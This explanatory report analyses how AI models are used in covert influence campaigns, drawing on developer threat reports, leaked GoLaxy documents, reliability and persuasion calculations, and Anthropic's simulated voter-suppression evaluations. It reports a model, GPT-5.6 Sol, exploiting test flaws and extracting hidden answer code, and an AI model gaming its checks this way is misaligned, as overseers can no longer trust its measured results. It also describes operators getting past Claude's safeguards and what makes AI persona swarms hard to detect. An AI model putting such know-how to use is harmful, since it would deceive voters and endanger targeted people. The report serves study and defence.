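AI developers now publish their own investigations of influence campaigns. In a threat report from September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The operators included governments, state media, commercial firms and an opposition movement in exile. Four of the nine operations divided the work among people, models and ordinary software in quite different ways.

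| Operation | Who planned it | What the operators automated | What lasted between sessions | Reach that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of about 70 fake news sites (GTG-54002) | A French advertising agency, apparently for paying clients | Writing, rewriting and publishing at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | A fixed prompt format, the websites and their linked accounts | Little engagement; Category Two |
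| Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) | An Istanbul technology company that sold access to it | Voter targeting, management of about 1,000 fake accounts, rewriting of news | Voter data, account records and engagement figures in custom software | No evidence of breakout; Category Two |
| Bangladeshi fake-news pipeline (GTG-54006) | One person | Headlines, stories, image prompts and scheduled uploads | A program with fixed instructions and folders of finished material | Videos on three platforms, no evidence of a wider audience; Category Three |
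| Shared agent for an Iranian opposition network (GTG-84006) | People linked to the movement, with an approval committee | Articles, profiles of targets and live chats in a real activist's name | Long-term memory files with rules, sources and doctrine | The movement's own media and amplifier accounts; authentic engagement unknown; Category Two |

The news network was large, but each of Claude's tasks was short. Claude rewrote real stories with a political slant for a particular audience, sometimes with opposite slants for different sites. Each rewrite was a separate task, so a poor article in Brazil had no effect on the next one in France. More than 250 other fake accounts on X amplified the articles. Central control made the operation efficient but also helped expose it. In September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of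 Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Investigators also used the sites' shared infrastructure to trace about 70 apparently separate newsrooms to a single operator.

In the Malaysian case, Claude's most important work was probably software engineering. The operator used it to build the system that sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to the monarchy, and the dashboards for managing the fake accounts. Once this software existed, a database could store much of the information the campaign needed, and ordinary code could carry out the routine steps. A campaign can therefore keep running on software a model built earlier, even if the model itself has no memory of it. Building that software may take a fair amount of agentic capability, but mostly before the campaign starts.

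The Bangladeshi operation shows that a campaign's running time is weak evidence of the model's time horizon. Its program prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts, always in the same format. It generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which suggests about a hundred batches. Other software turned the material into videos and scheduled them on YouTube at least a month ahead. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, and it clearly needed little supervision. But videos finished that far ahead couldn't be adapted to viewers' reactions to the previous week's videos. The pipeline could keep running because its steps hardly depended on one another.

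The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, comes closest to a persistent agent. Its members shared an agent platform in which each workspace had its own memory files. These contained approved sources, banned words, rules for managing accounts and, in one case, the movement's founding doctrine. The files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. Operators also had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operators analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

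A memory file of this kind gives each new session the organisation's beliefs and a list of words to avoid. This keeps hundreds of sessions consistent, but it does not determine what the organisation should do next. In Anthropic's account, the operators updated the rules themselves, and a committee approved the output. A separate operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates also used such a file. Its operator gave a persona called "Deadshot" one doctrine file, which set the same mission in hundreds of sessions, while the operator managed five lines of activity and about 300 fake influencer accounts.

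### How far AI has taken over each function

AI has taken over more of content production than of any other part of a campaign. In all four cases, Claude wrote or rewrote material in quantities that would once have needed a team. The smallest of the nine operations Anthropic described was similar. A Kenyan marketer chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, then asked for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous public opinion.

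Audience research is heading the same way. The Malaysian platform used census data and millions of voter records. The Iranian opposition network collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Two Russians who traveled around America for three weeks in 2014 can't have gathered anything as detailed, though a detailed profile is only useful if the campaign can reach the person it describes.

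Models also supply much of what a persona needs at the start, such as a biography, a writing style and a face. It is less clear from these cases whether they can keep hundreds of personas consistent for months without help. Many of the fake accounts did little more than repost and comment, which takes almost no memory. The cloned activist needed much more memory, because his contacts knew him and could compare what he said with his earlier statements.

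In every case, people chose the aim, but they have begun to delegate planning paperwork to AI. Operators linked to three Iranian state propaganda bodies had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals and a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad. Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude for employment contracts, job descriptions and recommendations on which staff to dismiss. But a model can write a plausible campaign plan in one session, without having to revise it as the campaign unfolds.

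Refusals may partly explain why models do so little planning in these reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI judged to be "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". Somebody was already planning and running those operations without ChatGPT's help. A developer's records of a model with safeguards therefore show what operators could get the model to do, which may be less than it can do.

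Distribution still depends mostly on ordinary software and on accounts or outlets that someone has to acquire. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. In the cases in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), ChatGPT again saved labour for people who already had an organisation. Operators asked it for code to automate routine work across several platforms and for help with their internal work reports.

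There is much less evidence of AI tracking how audiences respond and adjusting the campaign, the function that most clearly needs a long horizon. The Malaysian dashboards counted likes and views that the operation's own fake accounts had generated. The figures for one senior official ran into the millions, though Anthropic could not verify them. These numbers may help sell the service, but they don't measure how voters reacted. Anthropic does not describe a model changing a campaign's strategy because of real audiences' reactions in any of the nine cases. People may have done this without Anthropic seeing it, or nobody may have done it.

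AI has been of mixed help to operators trying to avoid exposure. Operators asked Claude to remove signs of machine writing and to make commissioned material look independent, and Russian operators asked ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. But using a commercial model also creates logs that the developer holds, and an operator can't delete those the way the Internet Research Agency could delete its own emails.

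OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in late August, describes an operation in which AI played an even smaller part. ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Its website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies that promoted the site. They relied largely on copying to produce the most elaborate part of the deception, a research institute with a plausible body of work.

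### Who reached an audience

According to Anthropic, most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. The main exceptions came from operations that used state media. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator produced material for Radio Lengo Songo. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner says the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the material daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four, the highest rating it gave any of the nine operations.

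Staff and contractors working for the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT also used Claude as an extra sub-editor. The published material that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air. Claude made these people more productive, but the audience came from the broadcaster. This fits Ben Tappin's argument, from the previous section, that differences in reach matter more than differences in persuasiveness. It also suggests that mediocre scripts on a state radio station may have more influence than a thousand fake accounts run by a private operator.

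The low reach of the other operations is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic can watch an operator choose targets and draft material, but once the content leaves its platform, it has to rely on public sources and other companies. It also banned several operators before they had time to build an audience, so we can infer little from their failure about what they would have achieved if left alone. Anthropic can also report only the operations it catches, so a more careful operator, or one who runs an open model on private computers, would not appear in the sample.

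The Category Three ratings of the Bangladeshi pipeline and the Burke Institute campaign need some care because they rest on rather different evidence. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi pipeline that rating because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the material had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted it. Under Nimmo's definitions, a campaign on several platforms without a breakout would be Category Two. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It found some signs of authentic audiences, including Telegram channels with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although typical posts received few views.

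An operation with a low category rating can still do harm. The Iranian opposition network was rated Category Two, but the cloned activist's contacts included people in Iran, and the network held profiles that recorded arrest histories. It could seriously harm those people even if no wider audience saw its messages. The same report describes a multi-day attempt to recruit informants in Syria, which is closer to targeting individuals than to mass influence.

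### GoLaxy's claims

The most ambitious claims about automated influence come from GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI firm that sells it. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. In August 2025, the Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson revealed 399 pages of its leaked internal documents, which they have since released in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. The company's main product is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. A Lawfare discussion with the two researchers describes it as a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas.

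The documents also list possible targets. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that they include dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed the material on Taiwan. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the group found a system for monitoring politicians, following public sentiment during elections and running coordinated campaigns to divide Taiwanese society.

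Benson told The Record that the personas' ability to adapt impressed him most. If they work as he describes, GoLaxy has automated at least part of what people still seem to do in Anthropic's cases. But the public accounts of the documents don't make clear whether the software can change a campaign's strategy and not just a persona's next reply, or how much of that work the company's nearly 1,000 employees do.

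Accounts also differ on how much GoLaxy has done. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company was already conducting subtle AI-driven operations. The New York Times, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, wrote more cautiously that GoLaxy "privately claims" it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. The company denied the allegations to the Times. Citing the researchers, Defense One (2025) reported that GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control of the firm.

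The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) treats GoLaxy as one of several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. Competition gives GoLaxy good reason to exaggerate what its software can do, especially in documents meant for clients. The leak is good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and whom it was watching. Showing that the personas changed anyone's mind would take something like the study of Twitter users in 2016, measuring the same people before and after they encountered the personas.

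## Why would planning, memory and adaptation limit what a campaign achieves?

In the operations that AI developers have caught, models wrote most of the content and people made most of the decisions. Handing those decisions to AI would save wages. It might also make campaigns more effective, depending on how much they gain from weeks of contact with the same audience and how hard that contact is to maintain.

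### From single messages to a false consensus

Schroeder and colleagues think the gain could be large. In their article on AI swarms, which *Science* published in January 2026, they define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memory,
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies,
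- operate with minimal human oversight, and
- can work across platforms.

A swarm could meet this definition without writing an unusually persuasive message. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central system. The agents could map social networks, choose which communities to join, and behave differently enough from one another to escape detectors that look for similar accounts. They could test variations of a message and spread the most effective ones. They could also stay active in a community around the clock for long periods and gradually shift how its members talk.

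The central danger in the article is "synthetic consensus", a more elaborate form of astroturfing. If agents plant the same view in several unconnected communities and like one another's posts, a reader may conclude that people of all kinds agree with it.

That inference depends on the voices seeming independent. Ten neighbours who each decide that the tap water is unsafe are better evidence than one neighbour who says so ten times. A swarm makes one source look like many, but this fails if readers notice the common source, as they might have with the French agency's near-identical articles. Each agent therefore needs its own history, habits and timing while it works toward the same goal as the others, which is why memory and coordination rank so high on the list.

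Some of the harms in the article need much less planning, memory and adaptation. For example, swarms could fill the web with text so that future language models learn from it, which takes a lot of text but hardly any memory. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already seems to publish mainly for the software that collects training data. Schroeder and colleagues also describe all these harms as conditional, since platform design and public scepticism could weaken them.

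Written out as premises, the argument for a limit set by agentic capability runs roughly as follows:

1. One post or conversation usually has a small effect, which fades.
2. A campaign can do better by returning to the same people, or by surrounding them with voices that seem independent.
3. Either method requires it to keep many identities and relationships consistent for weeks, and to change course when something isn't working.
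4. People can do this work, but their cost restricts how many relationships a campaign can maintain.
5. An AI system that did the work reliably would remove that restriction, so the lack of such a system is what holds AI campaigns back.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only the claim that planning, memory and adaptation limit what a campaign achieves, because the first premise would be false if a model could permanently change someone's mind in one conversation.

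### What repetition could add

Suppose one conversation moves a person 3 points and 80 per cent of the effect survives each week. After eight weeks, about 0.5 points remain (3 × 0.8⁸). Researchers measured a similar rate of decay in the month after a chat with GPT-4o, although longer follow-ups suggest that the last part of an effect fades more slowly.

Now suppose the conversation takes place every week and adds its full 3 points to whatever is left. After *n* conversations the effect is

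3 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8) = 15 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

This gives 12.5 points after eight conversations and approaches 15, the level at which a week's decay cancels a week's gain.

The effects of repeated conversations probably don't simply add up, because the best arguments get used early and the people who are easiest to persuade move first. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, the combined effect would peak at 3.9 points after the second and fall to 1.6 by the eighth. A new conversation might also only restore the original 3 points. Growing trust could instead make later conversations more persuasive, though Chen and colleagues note that long-term use would be expensive. Eight conversations could therefore have a combined effect of anywhere from under 2 points to more than 12, and the case for sustained campaigns is much stronger at the top of that range.

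Repetition doesn't by itself require planning. A calendar reminder and eight prepared scripts would be enough for eight weekly conversations. Memory matters because the other person remembers earlier conversations. Someone who told a persona in week two that her brother had lost his job will notice if it asks in week five how he is getting on at work.

### One relationship over eight weeks

An agent that does very well in any single exchange can still lose most of its relationships within two months, because a single serious error, such as contradicting the persona's life story, can end one. Three exchanges a week for eight weeks make 24 exchanges. If the agent avoids relationship-ending errors in each exchange with probability *q*, and errors are independent, the relationship survives with probability *q*²⁴. This is 29 per cent if *q* is 95 per cent, 79 per cent if *q* is 99 per cent and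 98 per cent if *q* is 99.9 per cent.

Error recovery changes this result substantially. If the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do damage, the chance of a fatal error at each contact falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). The table shows the share of threads that would survive, again with illustrative figures.

| Reliability per contact | Repairs no errors | Repairs half | Repairs four-fifths |
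|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29% | 54% | 79% |
| 99% | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | over 99% |

An agent that makes mistakes in 5% of its contacts but repairs 80% of those mistakes does as well as one that makes mistakes in 1% of its contacts and repairs none.

Other kinds of work provide some evidence for this picture. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the time-horizon measure. In early 2025, its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. They could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, which resembles much of the daily work of a campaign. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the research paper on the measure, attributed the gains up to that point mainly to greater reliability and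 a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Models have improved greatly since early 2025.

Agents may find it harder to recover from mistakes in conversation than in software. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside feedback. A coding agent gets that feedback when a test fails, but a persona that has made a mistake may get only a cool reply or silence, which could also mean that the other person is busy.

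The independence assumption is doubtful too. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If conversations are similar, an agent could handle some exchanges safely any number of times but fail every time at others, perhaps a request for a video call. Errors can also persist, because an agent that writes a false detail into its notes will repeat it in every later session. However, people forget things as well, and a friendship usually survives a mistake such as mixing up two brothers.

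### A thousand relationships at once

With 1,000 targets, the same schedule produces 1,000 × 3 × 8 = 24,000 contacts, each with a history that the agent must take into account. If a person needs ten minutes to read the history and reply, that is 4,000 hours of work in eight weeks, or twelve to thirteen full-time employees. The Internet Research Agency had more than eighty people on its American project, so a human organisation could manage a thousand relationships, but not a million, which would take about 12,500 employees.

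Running a model costs far less, about five cents per conversation in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. At that price, 24,000 contacts would cost $1,200, although rereading long histories would add to the total. The fourth premise therefore holds for campaigns that need personal contact with very large numbers of people, but not for one aimed at a few hundred officials or journalists.

Storing all those histories is relatively easy. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey, distinguishes a model's context length (how much text it can consider at once) from a system's long-term memory (whether information from one session is available in a later one). A database can provide long-term memory, as it did in the Malaysian operation. *The Horizon Gap* also reports that the same model can complete longer tasks when it runs within better software. An operator whose personas keep forgetting things may therefore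 need better software more than a better model.

Running many threads also adds a risk that a single relationship doesn't have, because one mistake can expose the whole network. Suppose that every serious error ends its thread and has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the entire campaign. With 1,000 threads, an agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable makes about 24 serious errors, and the campaign has a 79 per cent chance of getting through the eight weeks unexposed. At 99 per cent reliability, the agent makes about 214 errors and that chance falls to 12 per cent. At 95 per cent, it is less than one in a thousand. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but any fixed chance of exposure per error would produce the same pattern. A covert network therefore has to become more reliable as it grows to keep its risk of exposure from rising, and more persuasive messages can't substitute for that reliability.

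### Working time and calendar time

Time horizons are measured in human working time, so they can't be compared directly with the eight weeks that a campaign lasts. They also don't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually several times less, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

One thread in the illustration would take a person four hours (24 × 10 minutes) spread over two months, so METR would count it as at most a four-hour task. A thousand threads would not make a 4,000-hour task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows the earlier repairs can understand.

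Strategy is the part of a campaign that most resembles one long task. Suppose a manager spends two eight-hour days a week studying results and revising the plan, and each revision depends on the earlier ones. After eight weeks, the task amounts to 128 hours of work.

Models have already passed the four-hour mark, at least on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 110 minutes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached almost five hours by November 2025. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November. It added tasks that would take people far longer, according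 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These figures probably overstate what the same models could do in a campaign. METR's established tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for one kind of programming. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important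 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of the real tasks that AI can complete. But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, so OpenAI's data support his claim about what AI can do now better than they support any claim that progress has stalled.

The 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for a covert operation. To illustrate roughly, suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. A 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours then implies a 99 per cent horizon of only about 14 minutes. That is enough for one ten-minute contact, but at 99 per cent reliability per contact, a fifth of the threads still fail. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them. The results for GPT-5 also suggest that failures depend more on the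 type of task than on a steady risk per minute. But an operator worried about exposure should care much more about the 99 per cent horizon than the 50 per cent one.

### Learning from the audience

An agent can only adapt if it can tell what is working, and finding that out could be the difficult part. Schroeder and colleagues write that, "with sufficient signals", swarms may run millions of small tests and improve far faster than people.

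Suppose a campaign wants to know which of two messages changes attitudes more, and the true difference is 1 point on a 0-to-100 scale where people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25. A conventional test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference needs about 9,800 people for each message. If the campaign split its 1,000 targets in half, it could reliably detect only differences of about 4.4 points or more, which is larger than the whole 3-point effect of a conversation in the earlier example. A clever agent could reduce the noise by taking people's starting views into account, but it would still have only 1,000 targets, and real targets don't usually provide such ratings.

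Clicks and replies are much easier to collect than evidence of changed opinions, so an agent could learn quickly how to get more of them. But more clicks don't necessarily mean more changed minds, and the Internet Research Agency may have made the mistake of treating likes as a sign of persuasion.

An agent might also improve its metrics without doing its job. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated this cheating. An agent told to raise engagement could similarly have the campaign's other accounts like its posts, and the Malaysian operator's dashboards were already counting roughly that kind of engagement.

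Strategy is harder still, because its results come slowly and have many possible causes. If support for a policy rises by two points in eight weeks, the campaign can hardly tell which of its 24,000 contacts helped. *The Horizon Gap* finds the same difficulty throughout research on agents, where a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as the task gets longer. Developers have improved models fastest where software can check every answer, as in coding and maths. METR's November update also included work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. For example, Newsroom America reports that the models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Choosing a theme for a campaign seems more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

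How much adaptation helps depends on the feedback an agent gets. An agent that picks headlines for clicks sees the results within hours and doesn't need long-horizon capability. Changing opinion over months does require it, but even an excellent planner would learn slowly because it would get so little information from the audience.

### Is attention the real limit?

A rival explanation is that most covert campaigns achieve so little because hardly anyone notices or trusts them. If so, better planning and memory would improve the operation, but most people would still ignore it.

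Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining one extra supporter of a policy through video advertisements or chatbot conversations, with support measured about a month after contact. They assumed that a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points in the long run. The video had a similar effect in their experiment, but they assumed it would raise support by only 0.05 points in real life, where people pay less attention to advertisements.

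| Method | Cost of one exposure | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated reach and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 | 42 million viewers in a month, 21,000 persuaded |
| Unpaid chat, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chat for a $1 reward, advertised on Meta's platforms | $2.64 | $53 | 130 million adults see the advertisement, 57,000 persuaded |
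| Paid chat on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 110,000 users, 5,500 persuaded |

The chatbots' apparent cost advantage over video advertisements depends almost entirely on one assumption. Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect to 1 per cent of its experimental size, the most pessimistic guess in their survey of experts, but left the chatbot's effect at full size. They chose the low figure to be cautious and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. With their figures, the cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of the advertisement's experimental effect that remains in real life, or about $7 at the experts' median guess of 14 per cent. Advertisements are cheaper than every chatbot method as long as that share is above roughly 2 per cent.

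The estimates of reach don't depend on that choice, and they support the attention explanation more clearly. An advertiser can buy tens of millions of viewers within a month, but a chatbot can only talk with people who agree to a conversation. At the response rate Chen and colleagues got with the $1 offer, about 113,000 people would have to see the advertisement for 1,000 to have even a brief exchange with the chatbot.

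Better persuasion could lower a campaign's costs, but it wouldn't get people to start a conversation with the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a conversation with one of the newer models raised support for a policy on college tuition for immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. If an advantage of that size lasted, it would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about a third.

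### Could better agents earn attention?

Attention and agentic capability may not be separate limits, because a capable agent might win attention that a simpler one would have to buy. Chen and colleagues advertised a chat with a chatbot, which few people were looking for. A persona that has given useful advice in a parents' group for a year doesn't need to advertise, since its audience already reads what it writes. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents much like this, which join communities and win followers. People can also absorb a false consensus without any conversation, just by scrolling past comments, and Chen and colleagues accept that flooding social media might be cheaper than chatting.

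Keeping people's attention may be harder than getting it, and may limit a long campaign more than the agent's occasional errors do. If there is a 90 per cent chance after each of the 24 contacts that the other person is still interested enough for the next one, only about 9 per cent of the threads last to the end, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Raising that chance to 95 per cent more than triples the share, to 31 per cent, whereas raising the agent's reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of surviving threads by only about a quarter.

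An agent can partly influence a person's interest in staying in contact by remembering what they care about, writing at a good moment and avoiding politics for a fortnight. It can't control other reasons for losing touch, such as a new job or boredom with politics in general. Planning ability also doesn't guarantee that a campaign reaches the right audience, as the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter showed.

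Successful campaigns could also use up the attention that agents compete for. People have limited time to read, and a crowd of fake accounts is persuasive only while readers believe such crowds are real. Schroeder and colleagues expect that, if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, some users will retreat to private groups and others will rely on verified accounts, celebrities or professional journalists. The first capable swarms might therefore do much better than later ones, which might need a celebrity or a broadcaster to reach an audience.

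Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving two agents of different agentic capability the same accounts, budget, starting audience and persuasive skill, then comparing what each had achieved after eight weeks. If attention is the limit and agents can't earn it, the results should be nearly the same. If the more capable agent ends with a much larger audience, attention is still scarce, but agentic capability can help win it.

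## Can AI agents run a whole influence campaign in simulation?

A direct way to measure how much agentic capability adds to a campaign is to run the same campaign with different agents. Doing that covertly to real voters would be unethical, so researchers have built simulated social networks instead. Software simulates the platform, and language models play the people to be influenced, who are called simulated targets.

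Anthropic has run a test of this kind on its Claude models since spring 2026. It publishes the scores in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany a model's release.

### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Anthropic introduced the test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gets tools for using a mock social media platform, which simulates moderation and resistance to the campaign. A hypothetical user gives the model one of two aims. In the voter suppression scenario, it must run an astroturfing campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the domestic polarisation scenario, it must find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture.

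Each scenario has 70 success criteria, and a model's score is the average share it meets. In a later card, Anthropic gives the examples of posting at realistic times for a stated location and revising content in response to engagement data. Anthropic ran each scenario three times at each of three levels of platform friction (obstacles such as account suspensions).

The scores come from helpful-only models, which have had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The scores show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The fully trained Mythos Preview scored close to zero because it generally refused from the start.

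A released model that scores near zero could still be useful to a campaign. A request to suppress votes with fake accounts is easy to recognise, but a request for one small piece of such a plan is harder. The operators in Anthropic's threat report got Claude to write articles, software and profiles of targets despite its safeguards. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90 per cent of Anthropic's long adversarial test conversations about elections. In one conversation, it kept refusing to produce a list of supporters with made-up identities, but its refusals described how to construct one.

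The table shows the helpful-only scores on the 70 criteria. The last column is simple arithmetic and not a figure that Anthropic published.

| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 37.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 50.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% | 52.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.2% |
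| Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% | 57.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 43.3% | 47.1% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published on 24 April, says that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks without safeguards. But Opus 4.6 exceeded half in the voter suppression scenario, and neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 did so in the polarisation scenario. The statement is correct if Anthropic averaged the two scenarios, which it probably did, though the update doesn't say so. On this reading, Mythos Preview only just qualified, since its average of 50.8 per cent is about 71 of the 140 criteria in the two scenarios together, one more than half.

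### Which parts still needed people

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most of the operational steps. It named three things that the model could not do effectively on its own:

- manage personas and their networks,
- deliver content in a coordinated way, and
- carry out social engineering (manipulating people into doing or revealing something) at scale.

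Independent evaluators got results consistent with this assessment. All three tasks require the agent to keep track of many accounts or people at once, and none of them is writing good posts. This matches the division of labour in the real operations that developers have caught, and it fits the view that models are weaker at coordination than at persuasion.

In each scenario, Opus 4.8 met nine or ten more of the 70 criteria than Mythos Preview did. Anthropic reports that the gains came mainly from how the model responded to suspensions, the risk of detection and other friction, with a negligible difference in content quality and in how well it carried out the basic tasks. Opus 4.8 therefore did better mainly because it recovered from setbacks and persisted. Error recovery also made a large difference to the survival of relationships in the previous section's calculations.

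Newer models did not always do better. Mythos 5 came after Opus 4.8 but scored lower in both scenarios, and Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was much less capable than Opus 4.8 at running these campaigns. Anthropic judged that both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 would still need substantial human direction for many of the steps.

### A harder test

Anthropic rebuilt the test for Claude Opus 5 because platforms' defences and operators' methods had become more sophisticated. The scenarios stayed the same, but the model now runs a campaign lasting several simulated weeks on more than one platform. It must obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. It can read replies to its posts, and in some runs the operator changes the campaign's objective partway through.

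The difficulty levels now differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign, whereas before this update they differed in the amount of friction. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the highest level.

The new version is a better test of long-horizon agentic capability because an agent given a new objective mid-campaign has to revise its plan while dealing with the personas and posts it has already created. A model that only produced 50 good posts in advance would struggle.

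| Model (helpful-only) | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores can't be converted into the earlier percentages, and the order of the models also changed. Under the 70 criteria, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos 5 by about six percentage points on voter suppression and eight on polarisation. In the new test, Mythos 5 is three points ahead on voter suppression and half a point behind on polarisation. Opus 4.8 had been especially good at coping with friction, so it may have lost its lead because the difficulty levels now vary scale. But Anthropic changed the environment, the difficulty levels and the scoring together, so it's impossible to tell which change mattered. Small gaps between models are also hard to interpret because Anthropic gives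 no margin of error for these scores.

### Why the highest score was inconclusive

Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the helpful-only model "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns". The scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. To meet that threshold, a model must, among other things, run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. However, Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons.

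One reason is that the test appears to be saturated. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 points, so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. The model could be more capable than the simulation requires without scoring much higher.

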